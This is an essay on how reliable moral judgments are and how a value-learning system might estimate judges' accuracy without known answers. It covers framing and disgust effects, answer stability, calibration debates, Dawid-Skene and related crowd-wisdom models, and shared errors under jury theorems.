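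Later researchers used foul smells, dirty rooms and unpleasant films to induce disgust. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found that disgust made judgments harsher by about 0.11 standard deviations. They regard even this as an upper bound, because many of the experiments had flaws that could have produced a difference. Kumar and May point out that the effect was no longer significant after a correction for publication bias.

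A newer analysis, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), reached a different conclusion. It combined 101 studies with 18,180 participants and found an average effect of 0.40. But 40 of the studies measured how easily people feel disgust. Easily disgusted people may judge more strictly for other reasons, so these studies can't show that an irrelevant feeling changed anyone's judgment. The average effect in the other 61 studies was 0.30. Unpleasant tastes, smells and images had an effect of 0.41, while dirty surroundings (0.05) and tasks involving cleanliness (0.00) had almost none.

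Salvo and colleagues found no clear sign of publication bias, but they searched only for published studies up to October 2021. Some of their outcomes were political or religious attitudes rather than judgments about a case. Landy and Goodwin's estimate is safer for a learner to use because it includes unpublished studies and concerns moral judgments specifically.

The disgust experiments resemble research on *priming*, in which psychologists tried to influence people with subtle cues unrelated to the task. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, notes that other researchers could not reproduce many famous priming results, but the evidence for framing effects still looks solid.

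### The same person on the same case

People sometimes change their moral judgments when they are asked the same question again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions recurred, with the patients and their details reordered. The larger of the paper's two studies recruited 82 people, 52 of whom answered enough questions to be included in the analysis.

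One recurring question offered a choice between these two patients:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly hours of work afterwards | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

About 63% of the answers favoured A. On average, people gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. The other two controversial questions had similar results. On three questions where nearly everybody agreed, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six questions.

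Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, and when a pop-up window asked them to confirm, they went back less than 2% of the time. A person's answers to the controversial questions varied most when the two patients scored nearly equal on the weights that Boerstler and colleagues had inferred from all of that person's choices. The Boltzmann model predicts this if ΔV is the difference that the judge perceives.

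People's answers to moral dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others are similarly unstable. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their answer about what someone should do in such a dilemma.

This is noise in the strict sense, so asking the same person many times will average it out. The average is that person's usual answer, which may still be wrong.

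### Why a change in ratings is not an error rate

Many framing experiments report only a shift in average ratings, which doesn't show how many people changed their verdict. Suppose people rate an act from 1 to 7, where anything above 4 means "wrong", and a change of wording raises the average by one point. This could happen because everyone moved from 5 to 6, which changes no verdicts, or because one person in six moved from 1 to 7 and nobody else moved, which changes a sixth of them.

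The number of flips also depends on how close the case is to the line between "wrong" and "not wrong". The table assumes that ratings follow a bell curve and that the change moves everyone's rating by the same amount. In the borderline case, the averages before and after the change are equally far from the line, on opposite sides. In the clear case, the average starts two standard deviations from the line and moves towards it.

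| Size of the shift | Verdicts that flip in a borderline case | Verdicts that flip in a clear case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (framing, uncorrected) | 20% | 4% |
| 0.22 (framing, corrected) | 9% | 1.5% |
| 0.11 (disgust, uncorrected) | 4% | 0.7% |

Kumar and May observe that in most framing studies the average judgment stays on the same side of the scale. They know of no evidence that wording or order would stop people from condemning someone who deliberately poisons an innocent co-worker.

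Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that even if framing rarely changes which intuitions we have, it changes how strong they are, and that philosophers need to take this into account. A learner that records confidence as well as verdicts also needs to account for these changes in strength.

### From flipped answers to a minimum error rate

We can say more if we know how many people changed their answers. Suppose 100 people judge Ann's case both before and after reading about a much worse broken promise, and 20 of them change their answer. Assume that breaking the promise in Ann's case either is wrong or isn't, regardless of the order of the stories.

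Each of the twenty must have given one right answer and one wrong one. So at least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong, a minimum error rate of 10%. If the other 80 people were right both times, the error rate is exactly 10%. If they were wrong both times, 180 answers are wrong and the rate is 90%. In general, if a share *f* of people flip, then

f/2 ≤ error rate ≤ 1 − f/2

In *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions*, Sinhababu likewise holds that when a way of forming beliefs produces contradictory moral beliefs, this counts against its reliability, whichever belief is true.

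We can get a more exact figure if we assume that each answer is wrong with the same probability *e*, independently of the person's other answer. Two answers then differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a flip rate of 20% means that *e* is about 11% or about 89%. We can't tell which from the flip rate alone, because people who are wrong 89% of the time would contradict themselves as often as people who are wrong 11% of the time.

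When people answer the same question many times, their error rate is at least the share of their less common answers, which was about 14% for the two kidney patients above. This assumes that one patient had the better claim, because neither choice would be a mistake if the claims were equal.

### Are moral intuitions unreliable?

In 2008, Sinnott-Armstrong used framing effects to attack *moral intuitionism*, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. As Demaree-Cotton presents it, he argues that intuitions subject to framing effects are unreliable, that these effects occur in many circumstances, and that we ought to know this. He concludes that in those circumstances we need independent confirmation before we are justified in trusting an intuition. He doesn't conclude that moral beliefs are never justified.

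Demaree-Cotton replies that the argument depends on how often framing changes people's judgments. In one experiment, participants read about a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling, in one case to a stranger and in the other to a friend. When they read about the stranger first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse. When they read about the friend first, only 66% did. Demaree-Cotton infers that the order determined the judgments of 22% of people, while the other 78% would have judged the same way in either order.

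Across the significant effects in the survey, an average of 80% of judgments would have stayed the same. Sinnott-Armstrong's example of a belief too unreliable to trust had a 45% chance of being false, so Demaree-Cotton thinks he has not made his case. Most of the experiments also used strange and difficult dilemmas, where we would expect people's opinions to be weakest. The average would have been higher if it had included experiments that found no effect, and lower if it had included the disease problem, which was left out on the grounds that choosing a programme isn't a moral judgment.

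McDonald and colleagues object that subtracting one group's result from another's doesn't show how many people would change their answer. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another call an act acceptable. Perhaps only 20% of people would change their answer. But the 60% who accept the act under the first wording might all reject it under the second, while the other 40% do the reverse. Everyone would then change their answer, and the groups would still differ by 20 points. The difference therefore gives only the smallest possible share of people who would change their answer, so Demaree-Cotton's 80% is a best case. It is unlikely, though, that large numbers of people respond to the same change in wording in opposite ways.

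Researchers can address this by showing both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of *some* moral judgments. But in this design, people's first answer can influence their second. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, preferences in the disease problem moved closer to an even split when people had just seen a similar problem with the opposite wording.

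Outside the laboratory, several irrelevant influences may act at once. If three of them each independently determined a fifth of judgments, 49% of judgments would depend on at least one. Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on how such influences combine.

Demaree-Cotton is probably right that framing effects don't discredit moral intuitions in general. A learner can give less weight to judgments about close dilemmas, where the experiments found most of the instability, and more to judgments about clear ones, without having to decide whether 80% reliability is enough to justify an intuition.

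### Which circumstances are irrelevant?

All these calculations depend on knowing that the circumstance makes no moral difference, and people disagree about that. In one experiment, a man can save a group of people by shooting one person. When the man in the story was "Jim", 53% of non-philosophers said he was morally obliged to shoot, but when he was "you", 19% did. Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 9% saying so for "Jim" and 36% for "you".

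Sinnott-Armstrong counts this as a framing effect. Demaree-Cotton disagrees, because readers know much more about themselves than about Jim, including how well they could carry out the act and how it would affect them afterwards. Some of that may be morally relevant.

The disease problem has prompted a similar dispute. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second, so changing one's choice makes sense. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts should know that the numbers are meant to be exact, yet experts showed the effect as strongly as non-experts. If Mandel were right, the wording should also have had the same influence whether a problem came first or second, but it did not.

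Order could also be relevant because thinking about Push first may help someone notice something troubling about Switch that they would otherwise have missed. Their answer to Switch would then be better than the one they would have given had Switch come first. The minimum error rate would still be correct, because one of the two answers is wrong either way, but a learner that averaged them would lose the improvement.

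A larger problem would remain even if everyone agreed about which circumstances are irrelevant, because the method detects only errors that appear in some circumstances and not in others. Suppose that 90% of a society approve of slavery regardless of the wording, the order of the questions or the day. Nobody's answer changes, so the method gives a minimum error rate of zero, although 90% of the answers are wrong. By this measure, that society would look more reliable than the people who struggled to choose between two kidney patients.

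## Can the accuracy of moral judges be measured without known answers?

Asking the same person twice reveals only errors that change from one occasion to the next. But if several judges make mistakes independently, we can estimate how accurate each one is from how often each pair agrees, even if nobody knows the right answers. However, the agreement rates would be the same if all the judges were usually wrong, and the judges may be accurate about their society's conventions instead of moral truth.

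### Cummins's telescope

When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. The philosopher Robert Cummins thinks the proper reply was to *calibrate* the telescope by pointing it at objects of known size, shape and distance and seeing how it distorted them. In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, Cummins (1998) observes that philosophers fit theories to intuitions much as scientists fit theories to observations, but he doesn't think philosophers can calibrate their intuitions.

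Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, sets out what Cummins would require to calibrate intuition. The test needs a list of right answers that doesn't come from intuition or from any other source that still needs calibrating, such as experts' intuitions. It also can't rely on cases where everyone already agrees, because everyone would pass. A complete theory of the subject could supply the answers, but someone who had that theory would no longer need intuitions, so Cummins concludes that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

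The corrected judgments in Tom's case would fail this standard, because a well-informed judge with no stake still relies on moral intuition.

### Does eyesight pass the test?

Irikefe replies that eyesight would also fail Cummins's calibration requirement. An eye specialist who tests your vision with a chart has to see the chart too. Someone could test the specialist's eyes, but that person's eyes would also need testing, so eventually we have to trust eyesight that nobody has calibrated. Galileo's case was also less clear-cut than Cummins suggests. Edouard Machery points out that Galileo could check his telescope against towers on earth but not against the moon's craters, which left room for his opponents to object.

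Brian Weatherson sees a difference between perception and intuition, because we can check sight against touch or hearing. Irikefe answers that nobody has calibrated those senses either, so this is like checking one uncalibrated thermometer against another. But that can be informative. If two thermometers of different makes rise and fall together all week, they are probably both responding to the temperature. (They might still both read two degrees too high.)

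People also get feedback on their eyesight, for example by falling when they misjudge a step, but someone who misjudges a promise may never find out. Avner Baz makes a similar point about philosophers' judgments. Irikefe replies that feedback doesn't guarantee accuracy, and cites a survey of almost 700 Americans who compared photographs of the crowds at two presidential inaugurations. Among Donald Trump's voters, 15% wrongly said that his crowd was larger, compared with 3% of non-voters. This shows that people can ignore clear evidence, but anyone in doubt could still count the heads, whereas Ann's case has nothing similar to count.

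Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues propose a less demanding test, *extrapolative calibration*. It starts from a limited set of cases where we have reason to trust our intuitions, then uses a theory of how intuition works to extend that trust to other cases. They doubt that philosophers can do this yet, because they know of no theory that would justify extending our trust in everyday intuitions to philosophers' examples.

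Irikefe thinks there is one. We judge philosophers' examples with the same abilities we use every day to tell kindness from cruelty, so we can provisionally trust our intuitions about "mundane" cases, meaning those that could easily happen in the world as it is. Winning the lottery is unlikely but still mundane, while being teleported is not. If experiments show that people's intuitions about a mundane case are unstable, we should stop trusting them.

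Ann's case is clearly mundane, but so was slavery in societies that practised it, so this rule would not have made anyone there suspicious of their approval. Much of Irikefe's evidence for reliability is also evidence of agreement. In one study across 23 countries, for example, roughly 70% to 90% of people gave the standard answer about whether a character in a story knew something or had only been right by luck. To infer accuracy from agreement, we need to know how the judges' errors are related.

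### Three judges and no answer key

Suppose three people judge the same large set of acts. Each is as likely to be right about wrong acts as about acceptable ones, and they make their mistakes independently. Call their accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first two agree at a rate of

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which we can rearrange as

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

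The quantity 2p − 1 measures how much better a judge does than guessing. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for someone who flips a coin, and negative for someone who is usually wrong.

One pair of judges isn't enough to find p₁. If they agree 74% of the time, their accuracies could be 90% and 80%, or 100% and 74%. A third judge provides two more equations. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include the first judge, then dividing by the equation for the other pair, leaves only p₁:

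(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose the first and second judges agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. The right-hand side is then 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So 2p₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and p₁ is either 0.9 or 0.1. The same method gives 0.8 or 0.2 for the second judge and 0.7 or 0.3 for the third.

Every pair of judges here agrees more than half the time, but a judge who is usually right and one who is usually wrong would disagree more than half the time. So the judges are either all usually right, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, or all usually wrong, with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

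The method needs many cases. With only 100, an agreement rate could easily be four percentage points off. If the three rates were 70%, 66% and 66%, the higher estimate for the first judge would be 82% instead of 90%.

Sometimes the calculation gives an impossible result. Agreement rates of 90%, 90% and 80% imply that the first judge is right about 102% of the time. Unless sampling error explains this, at least one assumption must be false. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) recommends treating impossible results as a warning that an assumption may be false.

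### Judges who lean towards one answer

This calculation doesn't fit judges who are quick to condemn, because they make more mistakes about acceptable acts than about wrong ones. A more general model gives each judge a separate hit rate and false alarm rate. Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it a "workhorse" for combining the answers of many annotators.

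To see how many judges the model needs, we can compare the number of quantities it has to estimate with the number a learner can observe. Three judges can answer a yes-or-no question in eight combinations. The frequencies of these combinations add up to one, so seven of them are independent. The model also has seven unknowns: two rates for each judge and the share of acts that are really wrong.

| Judges | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
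|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Having as many observed frequencies as unknowns doesn't guarantee a solution. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, explain that three judges are enough if their errors are independent and each judge's answers depend at least partly on the truth. Even then, a mirror-image solution with right and wrong swapped fits the data equally well. A fourth judge provides more frequencies than unknowns, and the extra ones can be used to check the model's assumptions.

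To find the solution, a program can start by treating the majority's answers as correct. It uses those answers to estimate each judge's error rates, uses the error rates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The solution it reaches may not be the best one.

Two judges can be enough if they judge two groups of cases. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed this in 1980 for medical tests. The groups must contain different shares of positive cases, and each test must have the same error rates in both. There are then six unknowns, which are the share of positive cases in each group and the false positive and false negative rates of each test, and six independent frequencies from which to estimate them.

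For example, suppose two judges read about acts taken from police reports and from letters to an advice column.

| | Police reports | Advice column |
|---|---|---|
| First judge condemns | 62% | 34% |
| Second judge condemns | 40% | 20% |
| Both condemn | 33.2% | 12.4% |

If both judges condemn wrong acts more often than acceptable ones, only one solution fits. The first judge condemns 90% of wrong acts and 20% of acceptable ones, while the second condemns 60% and 10%. In the police reports, 60% of the acts are wrong, compared with 20% in the letters. But the solution assumes that the judges are as strict about crimes as about family quarrels, which may well be false.

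Researchers have tested both methods where they knew the right answers. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applied the Hui–Walter method to two programs that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, with men and women as the two groups. The estimated range for the share of high earners included the true share for men and came within 0.007 of the true share for women, but only some of the other estimates were close.

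Hanada and Futami tested the Dawid–Skene model on photographs that three people had each labelled as showing an animal or a vehicle. When they adjusted a program's probabilities to match the people's average answers, the program scored better against those answers but worse against the photographs' reference labels. Correcting for the people's estimated error rates had the opposite effect, so the correction worked in this test even though nobody could be sure that the people's errors were independent.

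### Choosing between mirror images

More data can't show whether the three judges are fairly good or terrible, because swapping "wrong" and "not wrong" throughout the model leaves every predicted frequency unchanged. Hanada and Futami resolve this by assuming that a chosen annotator is more likely to say "yes" when the answer is yes. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) starts its search from the assumption that most annotators usually give the right label.

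This assumption is easy to accept for photographs of animals, but a debunker would dispute it for morality. Still, it is a much weaker assumption than a full answer key. One firm moral belief can be enough to distinguish good judges from their mirror images. Suppose all three judges condemn torturing a prisoner for fun, and we are certain that this is wrong. Good judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would all condemn it with probability 0.504, while their mirror images, with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, would do so with probability 0.006. This case therefore favours the hypothesis that the judges are good by 84 to 1.

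Cummins would object that our certainty about torture is another intuition, and one that everybody shares. He would be right, so the method can't persuade someone who doubts all moral judgments. But someone who trusts a few of them can use those to learn how far to trust the judges on harder questions, provided that the easy and hard questions concern the same kind of truth.

### What are the judges tracking?

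The model looks for a hidden variable that explains why the judges agree. Moral truth is one candidate, but local convention is another.

Suppose the three judges answer by recalling what their society accepts, and are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate about that. Suppose also that convention matches moral truth in 75% of cases, and that the judges recall it equally well whether or not it matches. Their moral accuracies are then only 70%, 65% and 60%. The three pairs of judges still agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, so the formula still estimates their accuracies as 90%, 80% and 70%. It would give the same estimates if convention matched the truth only half the time, although each judge's moral accuracy would then be 50%.

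These three judges all tend to go wrong wherever convention does, so their errors about moral truth are not independent (the next section discusses shared errors). A fourth judge of the same kind wouldn't expose the problem, because the judges' errors are independent when measured against convention. The torture case wouldn't help either if convention also condemns torture.

Some conventions may not reflect any underlying fact. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* describes a theory by Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, using the example of Alice and Bob, who both want the last cookie. On this theory, there is no common scale for comparing how much each would enjoy it, and so no fact about which choice would produce more happiness. Alice and Bob settle on a convention that could have been different. If several people who knew the convention judged who should get the cookie, the Dawid–Skene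 model could rate them all as highly accurate.

The essay *Learning values, or defining them?* argues that it is hard to make a procedure converge on true human values when nobody has a satisfactory definition of them. It favors asking instead whether the procedure itself is a good definition. The Dawid–Skene model does not seem to be one, because in a slaveholding society it could define "wrong" as whatever that society condemned.

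The model could still do better than a majority vote in such a society. Suppose customs fell into two groups, one condemned by about 10% of people and the other by about 1%. The model could detect the two groups and, once someone specified which label means "wrong", classify the first group as wrong despite its 90% approval. If slavery were in that group, this would be a real success. But the group might instead contain customs that were merely new or foreign, and the verdicts alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two cases.

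### Answers that are more popular than people expect

The Dawid–Skene model needs answers to many questions. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method that needs only one. People answer the question and predict how others will answer it. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more popular than people predicted.

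*Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* gives the example of whether Los Angeles is west of Reno, Nevada. It is east of Reno, but most people think it is west. Suppose 65% answer "yes", and people predict on average that 75% will. "No" then gets 35% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%, so the method picks "no". This works because people who know the right answer often also know that it surprises others, while people who are mistaken expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

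The method might also have worked on slavery. The lenient judges in the discussion of signal detection condemn 10% of wrong customs and 1.1% of acceptable ones. If they know these rates but aren't sure whether slavery is wrong, their predictions of how many judges condemn it will fall between the two, perhaps averaging 4%. In fact, 10% condemn it, so condemnation is surprisingly popular and the method correctly selects "wrong". The learner can infer from the predictions how lenient its judges are, which it couldn't work out from their verdicts alone.

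However, this requires people to know how opinion would differ if slavery were *not* wrong. They are more likely to base their predictions on what they hear around them, and so to underestimate views that people keep to themselves. If 10% of a society secretly think interracial marriage is wrong, and everyone guesses that 5% do, the method would side with the 10%.

Prelec and colleagues suggest applying their method to artistic merit and to legal and historical disputes, as well as to plain facts. Nobody appears to have tested it on moral questions. Researchers could easily collect the votes and predictions, but they would have no agreed answers to check the results against.

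### Paying people to be honest

An earlier method, the *Bayesian truth serum*, also uses people's predictions, and researchers have tried it on moral questions. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, designed it to reward honest answers when nobody can check whether they are true. People tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so they expect it to be more common than other people do. If everyone else is answering honestly, a person's real opinion is therefore the answer they should most expect to be more common than the group predicts. The method rewards such answers, as well as accurate predictions.

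The part of the score that depends on a person's own answer is

log(actual share giving the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

*Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge* (Schoenegger, 2021) gives an example in which five people say whether John Locke or Mary Astell was the better philosopher. Two of them (40%) choose Locke. The five also predict Locke's share of the answers, at 65%, 30%, 20%, 55% and 30%. The geometric mean of these predictions (the fifth root of their product) is 36.45%, so choosing Locke scores 0.04. Choosing Astell scores 0.02. Both answers earn a positive score, although they can't both be right. The ordinary average of the predictions for Locke is exactly 40%, the same as his actual share, so surprisingly popular voting would produce a tie.

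In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues tested the serum by asking people to flip a coin five times and paying them a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would have included about 50% tails. Tails made up 43% of reported flips without the serum and 47% with it. Participants were told that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that high scorers would get a bonus, but not how the scoring worked.

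Schoenegger gave 402 people seven questions from experimental philosophy, including one about whether torture is permissible and one about moral responsibility. The Bayesian truth serum significantly changed the pattern of answers to four questions, but not to those two. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen repeated the experiment with 706 people and found no significant difference from the control group on any of the seven questions, though the experiment might have missed small effects. People may already have been answering honestly, or the chance of a £1 bonus may have made little difference.

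Even a perfect truth serum would only improve honesty. It could help a learner in a slaveholding society if many people privately thought slavery was wrong but were afraid to say so. It would not correct the judgments of people who sincerely approved of slavery.

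## What does agreement show when judges share errors?

Widespread agreement on a moral question would be strong evidence for the shared answer if people made their mistakes independently. But when judges share a source of error, a thousand of them may provide no more evidence than ten, and a unanimous verdict can be weaker evidence than a divided one. The conclusion a learner should draw from agreement therefore depends on why people agree.

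### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the modern version. If the members are independent and equally likely to be right, and each is right more than half the time, then a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and that probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

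If judges err independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three judges, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. This is because the share of correct votes in a large group is almost always close to 60%, which is enough for a majority.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, explain why judges who vote in secret and never talk to one another may still not be independent. Suppose that sunny weather makes jurors think better of a defendant. If one juror says "innocent", it is more likely to be sunny, so the next juror is more likely to say "innocent" too, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Similarly, Ann's judges may never have met, but they could all have been influenced by growing up with stories in which people who break promises come to a bad end.

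### Two compasses

Beckstead illustrates the problem with two compasses. The first has a needle that wobbles, but its errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, so anyone who watches it long enough can work out where north is. Someone makes the second compass by looking at the first once and setting the new needle to point the same way. This needle also wobbles, but watching it longer only gives a better estimate of the direction in which it was set, which may not be north.

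Suppose each reading from the first compass is typically off by 30 degrees. The average of 100 readings will typically be off by only 3 degrees. If the second compass wobbles just as much around its setting, the average of 100 readings will still typically be off by about 30 degrees, nearly all of it from that single glance. As Beckstead says, the second compass is better than nothing, but taking more readings won't make their average converge on north.

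### How many independent judges is a crowd worth?

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent judges whose average answer would be as precise as the crowd's. For n judges it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. For the second compass, ρ is 0.5, so any number of readings is worth less than two independent ones.

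A correlation of 0.1 between judges' errors has a large effect on a crowd, though it may seem small for any two judges. If each judge is right 70% of the time, then when one is wrong, another is wrong 37% of the time instead of 30%.

| Judges | Effective number if ρ is 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 |
| Any number | Less than 10 |

The last nine hundred judges together add less than one independent opinion. In the promise case, ten judges would be equivalent to 5.3 independent ones. As a rough correction, we can shrink the logarithm of the odds in the same proportion, which lowers the odds that Ann would be wrong from 30:1 to about 6:1.

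This correction discounts every result by the same proportion, whether the judges split seven to three or all agree. But some causes of shared error make unanimous agreement suspicious.

### When everyone agrees

Suppose judges are 70% accurate, but there is a 20% chance that a common cause makes them all say "permissible" whatever the truth. It might be a taboo on criticising a custom. If n judges all say "permissible", the odds that the custom is permissible are multiplied by

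(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7ⁿ) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3ⁿ)

| Unanimous judges | Odds for "permissible" if judges are independent | Odds with a possible common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 5.4 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 69 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 4,800 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

The evidence from unanimous agreement is strongest with two judges and weakens as more are added. Even if the custom is permissible, ten independent judges will all call it permissible less than 3% of the time. When all ten do, by far the most likely explanation is the common cause, which would have produced the same answers even if the custom were wrong.

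In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in police line-ups. In their model, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and in those, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

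Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant in an ordinary capital case went free if all 23 judges voted to condemn. In the line-up model, 23 unanimous witnesses leave the probability of guilt barely above one half.

Dissent can therefore make the majority more convincing. If nine of the ten judges say "permissible" and one says "wrong", the taboo can't have determined their answers, because it would have made all ten agree. The odds for "permissible" rise to about 880 to 1. This inference would be dangerous in the slavery example, where 90% approve, because a learner using this model would take the one person in ten who condemned slavery as proof that the other nine had judged freely.

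A common cause need not affect every judge's verdict. It could make each judge say "permissible" 90% of the time, whatever the truth.

| Verdicts ("permissible" to "wrong") | Independent judges | Common cause affects all | Common cause affects most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 4,800 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 9 to 1 | 880 to 1 | 880 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 8 to 2 | 161 to 1 | 161 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 |
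| 7 to 3 | 30 to 1 | 30 to 1 | 12 to 1 |

In the last column, a seven-to-three split is the best evidence that the custom is permissible.

These calculations also assume that the common cause is equally likely whether or not the custom is wrong. It may be more likely when the custom is wrong, for instance if people profit from it and would rather not think about its victims. If the probability of a taboo that silences everyone is 30% for wrong customs and 10% for permissible ones, ten unanimous approvals favour "wrong" by 2.4 to 1.

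### Can a large group still do better than one judge?

Condorcet's theorem fails when judges share errors, but part of its conclusion still holds. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that if judges don't influence one another, their opinions are independent once we account for all their common causes. If we know the jurors are all deciding on a sunny day, for example, we learn nothing more about the weather from one juror's opinion.

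Some common causes lead most people to the wrong answer, so a theorem that assumes judges are right more than half the time in *all* circumstances does not apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later theorem that assumes only that helpful circumstances are at least as common as equally misleading ones. Larger groups are still more accurate under this theorem, but their accuracy approaches a limit equal to the probability that circumstances are helpful plus half the probability that they are neutral.

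For example, suppose judges are right 70% of the time on the four fifths of questions where their upbringing helps, and 30% of the time on the rest. One judge is right 62% of the time overall. The majority of a very large group is right 80% of the time, because it is almost always right on the first kind of question and almost always wrong on the second. A learner that used only the 62% figure and assumed independent errors would predict that a majority of 101 judges is right 99% of the time.

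Krishna Ladha's 1993 theorem, which Dietrich and Spiekermann later generalised, covers judges whom an observer cannot tell apart. Under this theorem too, larger groups can be more reliable but do not become infallible. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that, with a suitable voting rule, a group will still approach certainty if the average covariance between voters, a measure of how much their errors tend to occur together, becomes small as the group grows.

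So it matters how widely people share each influence. Suppose a hundred teachers each have ten pupils, who repeat what they were taught. The thousand pupils provide as much evidence as a hundred independent judges if the teachers are independent, and adding more teachers would increase that evidence. Adding more teachers would increase it much less if they had all learned from one book.

### Many versions of one case

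One person's verdicts on similar cases can also share an error. Suppose a researcher writes fifty versions of the promise case, changing the friend, the day and the wage. A judge who gives promises too much weight will make much the same mistake in all of them.

The table divides the error in a typical verdict into four parts. The shares are invented.

| Source of error | Share of the variance | Do more people average it out? | Do more versions average it out? |
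|---|---|---|---|
| The whole society overrates promises | 10% | No | No |
| This judge overrates promises | 30% | Yes | No |
| The wording of this version misleads everyone | 10% | No | Yes |
| This judge misreads this version | 50% | Yes | Yes |

With these shares, one person's verdicts on all fifty versions are worth about 2.4 independent verdicts. A thousand people's verdicts on a single version are worth about 5. If all thousand people judge all fifty versions, their 50,000 verdicts are worth just under 10, because adding people or versions cannot remove the error that the whole society makes about promises.

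The same applies to the runaway-train cases, which philosophers have varied in many ways. A moral theory that conflicts with our verdicts on thirty of them may have only one or two independent pieces of evidence against it. (Beckstead recommends testing theories against whole classes of judgments, a method that a later section discusses.)

### Is moral consensus evidence?

Philosophers have often cited moral disagreement to argue that there are no objective moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) reviews the replies. Realists can blame much of the disagreement on ignorance, prejudice or self-interest. Derek Parfit thought it was too early to give up on agreement because secular moral reasoning has a short history. Michael Smith was optimistic because he thought moral argument tends to produce agreement.

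In *The Argument from Agreement*, Sauer (2019) draws the opposite lesson from agreement. He says that if there were mind-independent moral facts, we would expect a lot of moral disagreement. He thinks we find little, and concludes that moral realism is false.

The two arguments against realism are hard to combine. If finding a lot of disagreement would make realism less likely, then by Bayes' rule finding little must make it more likely. Someone could accept both arguments only by holding that realism predicts a moderate amount of disagreement, so that either extreme counts against it.

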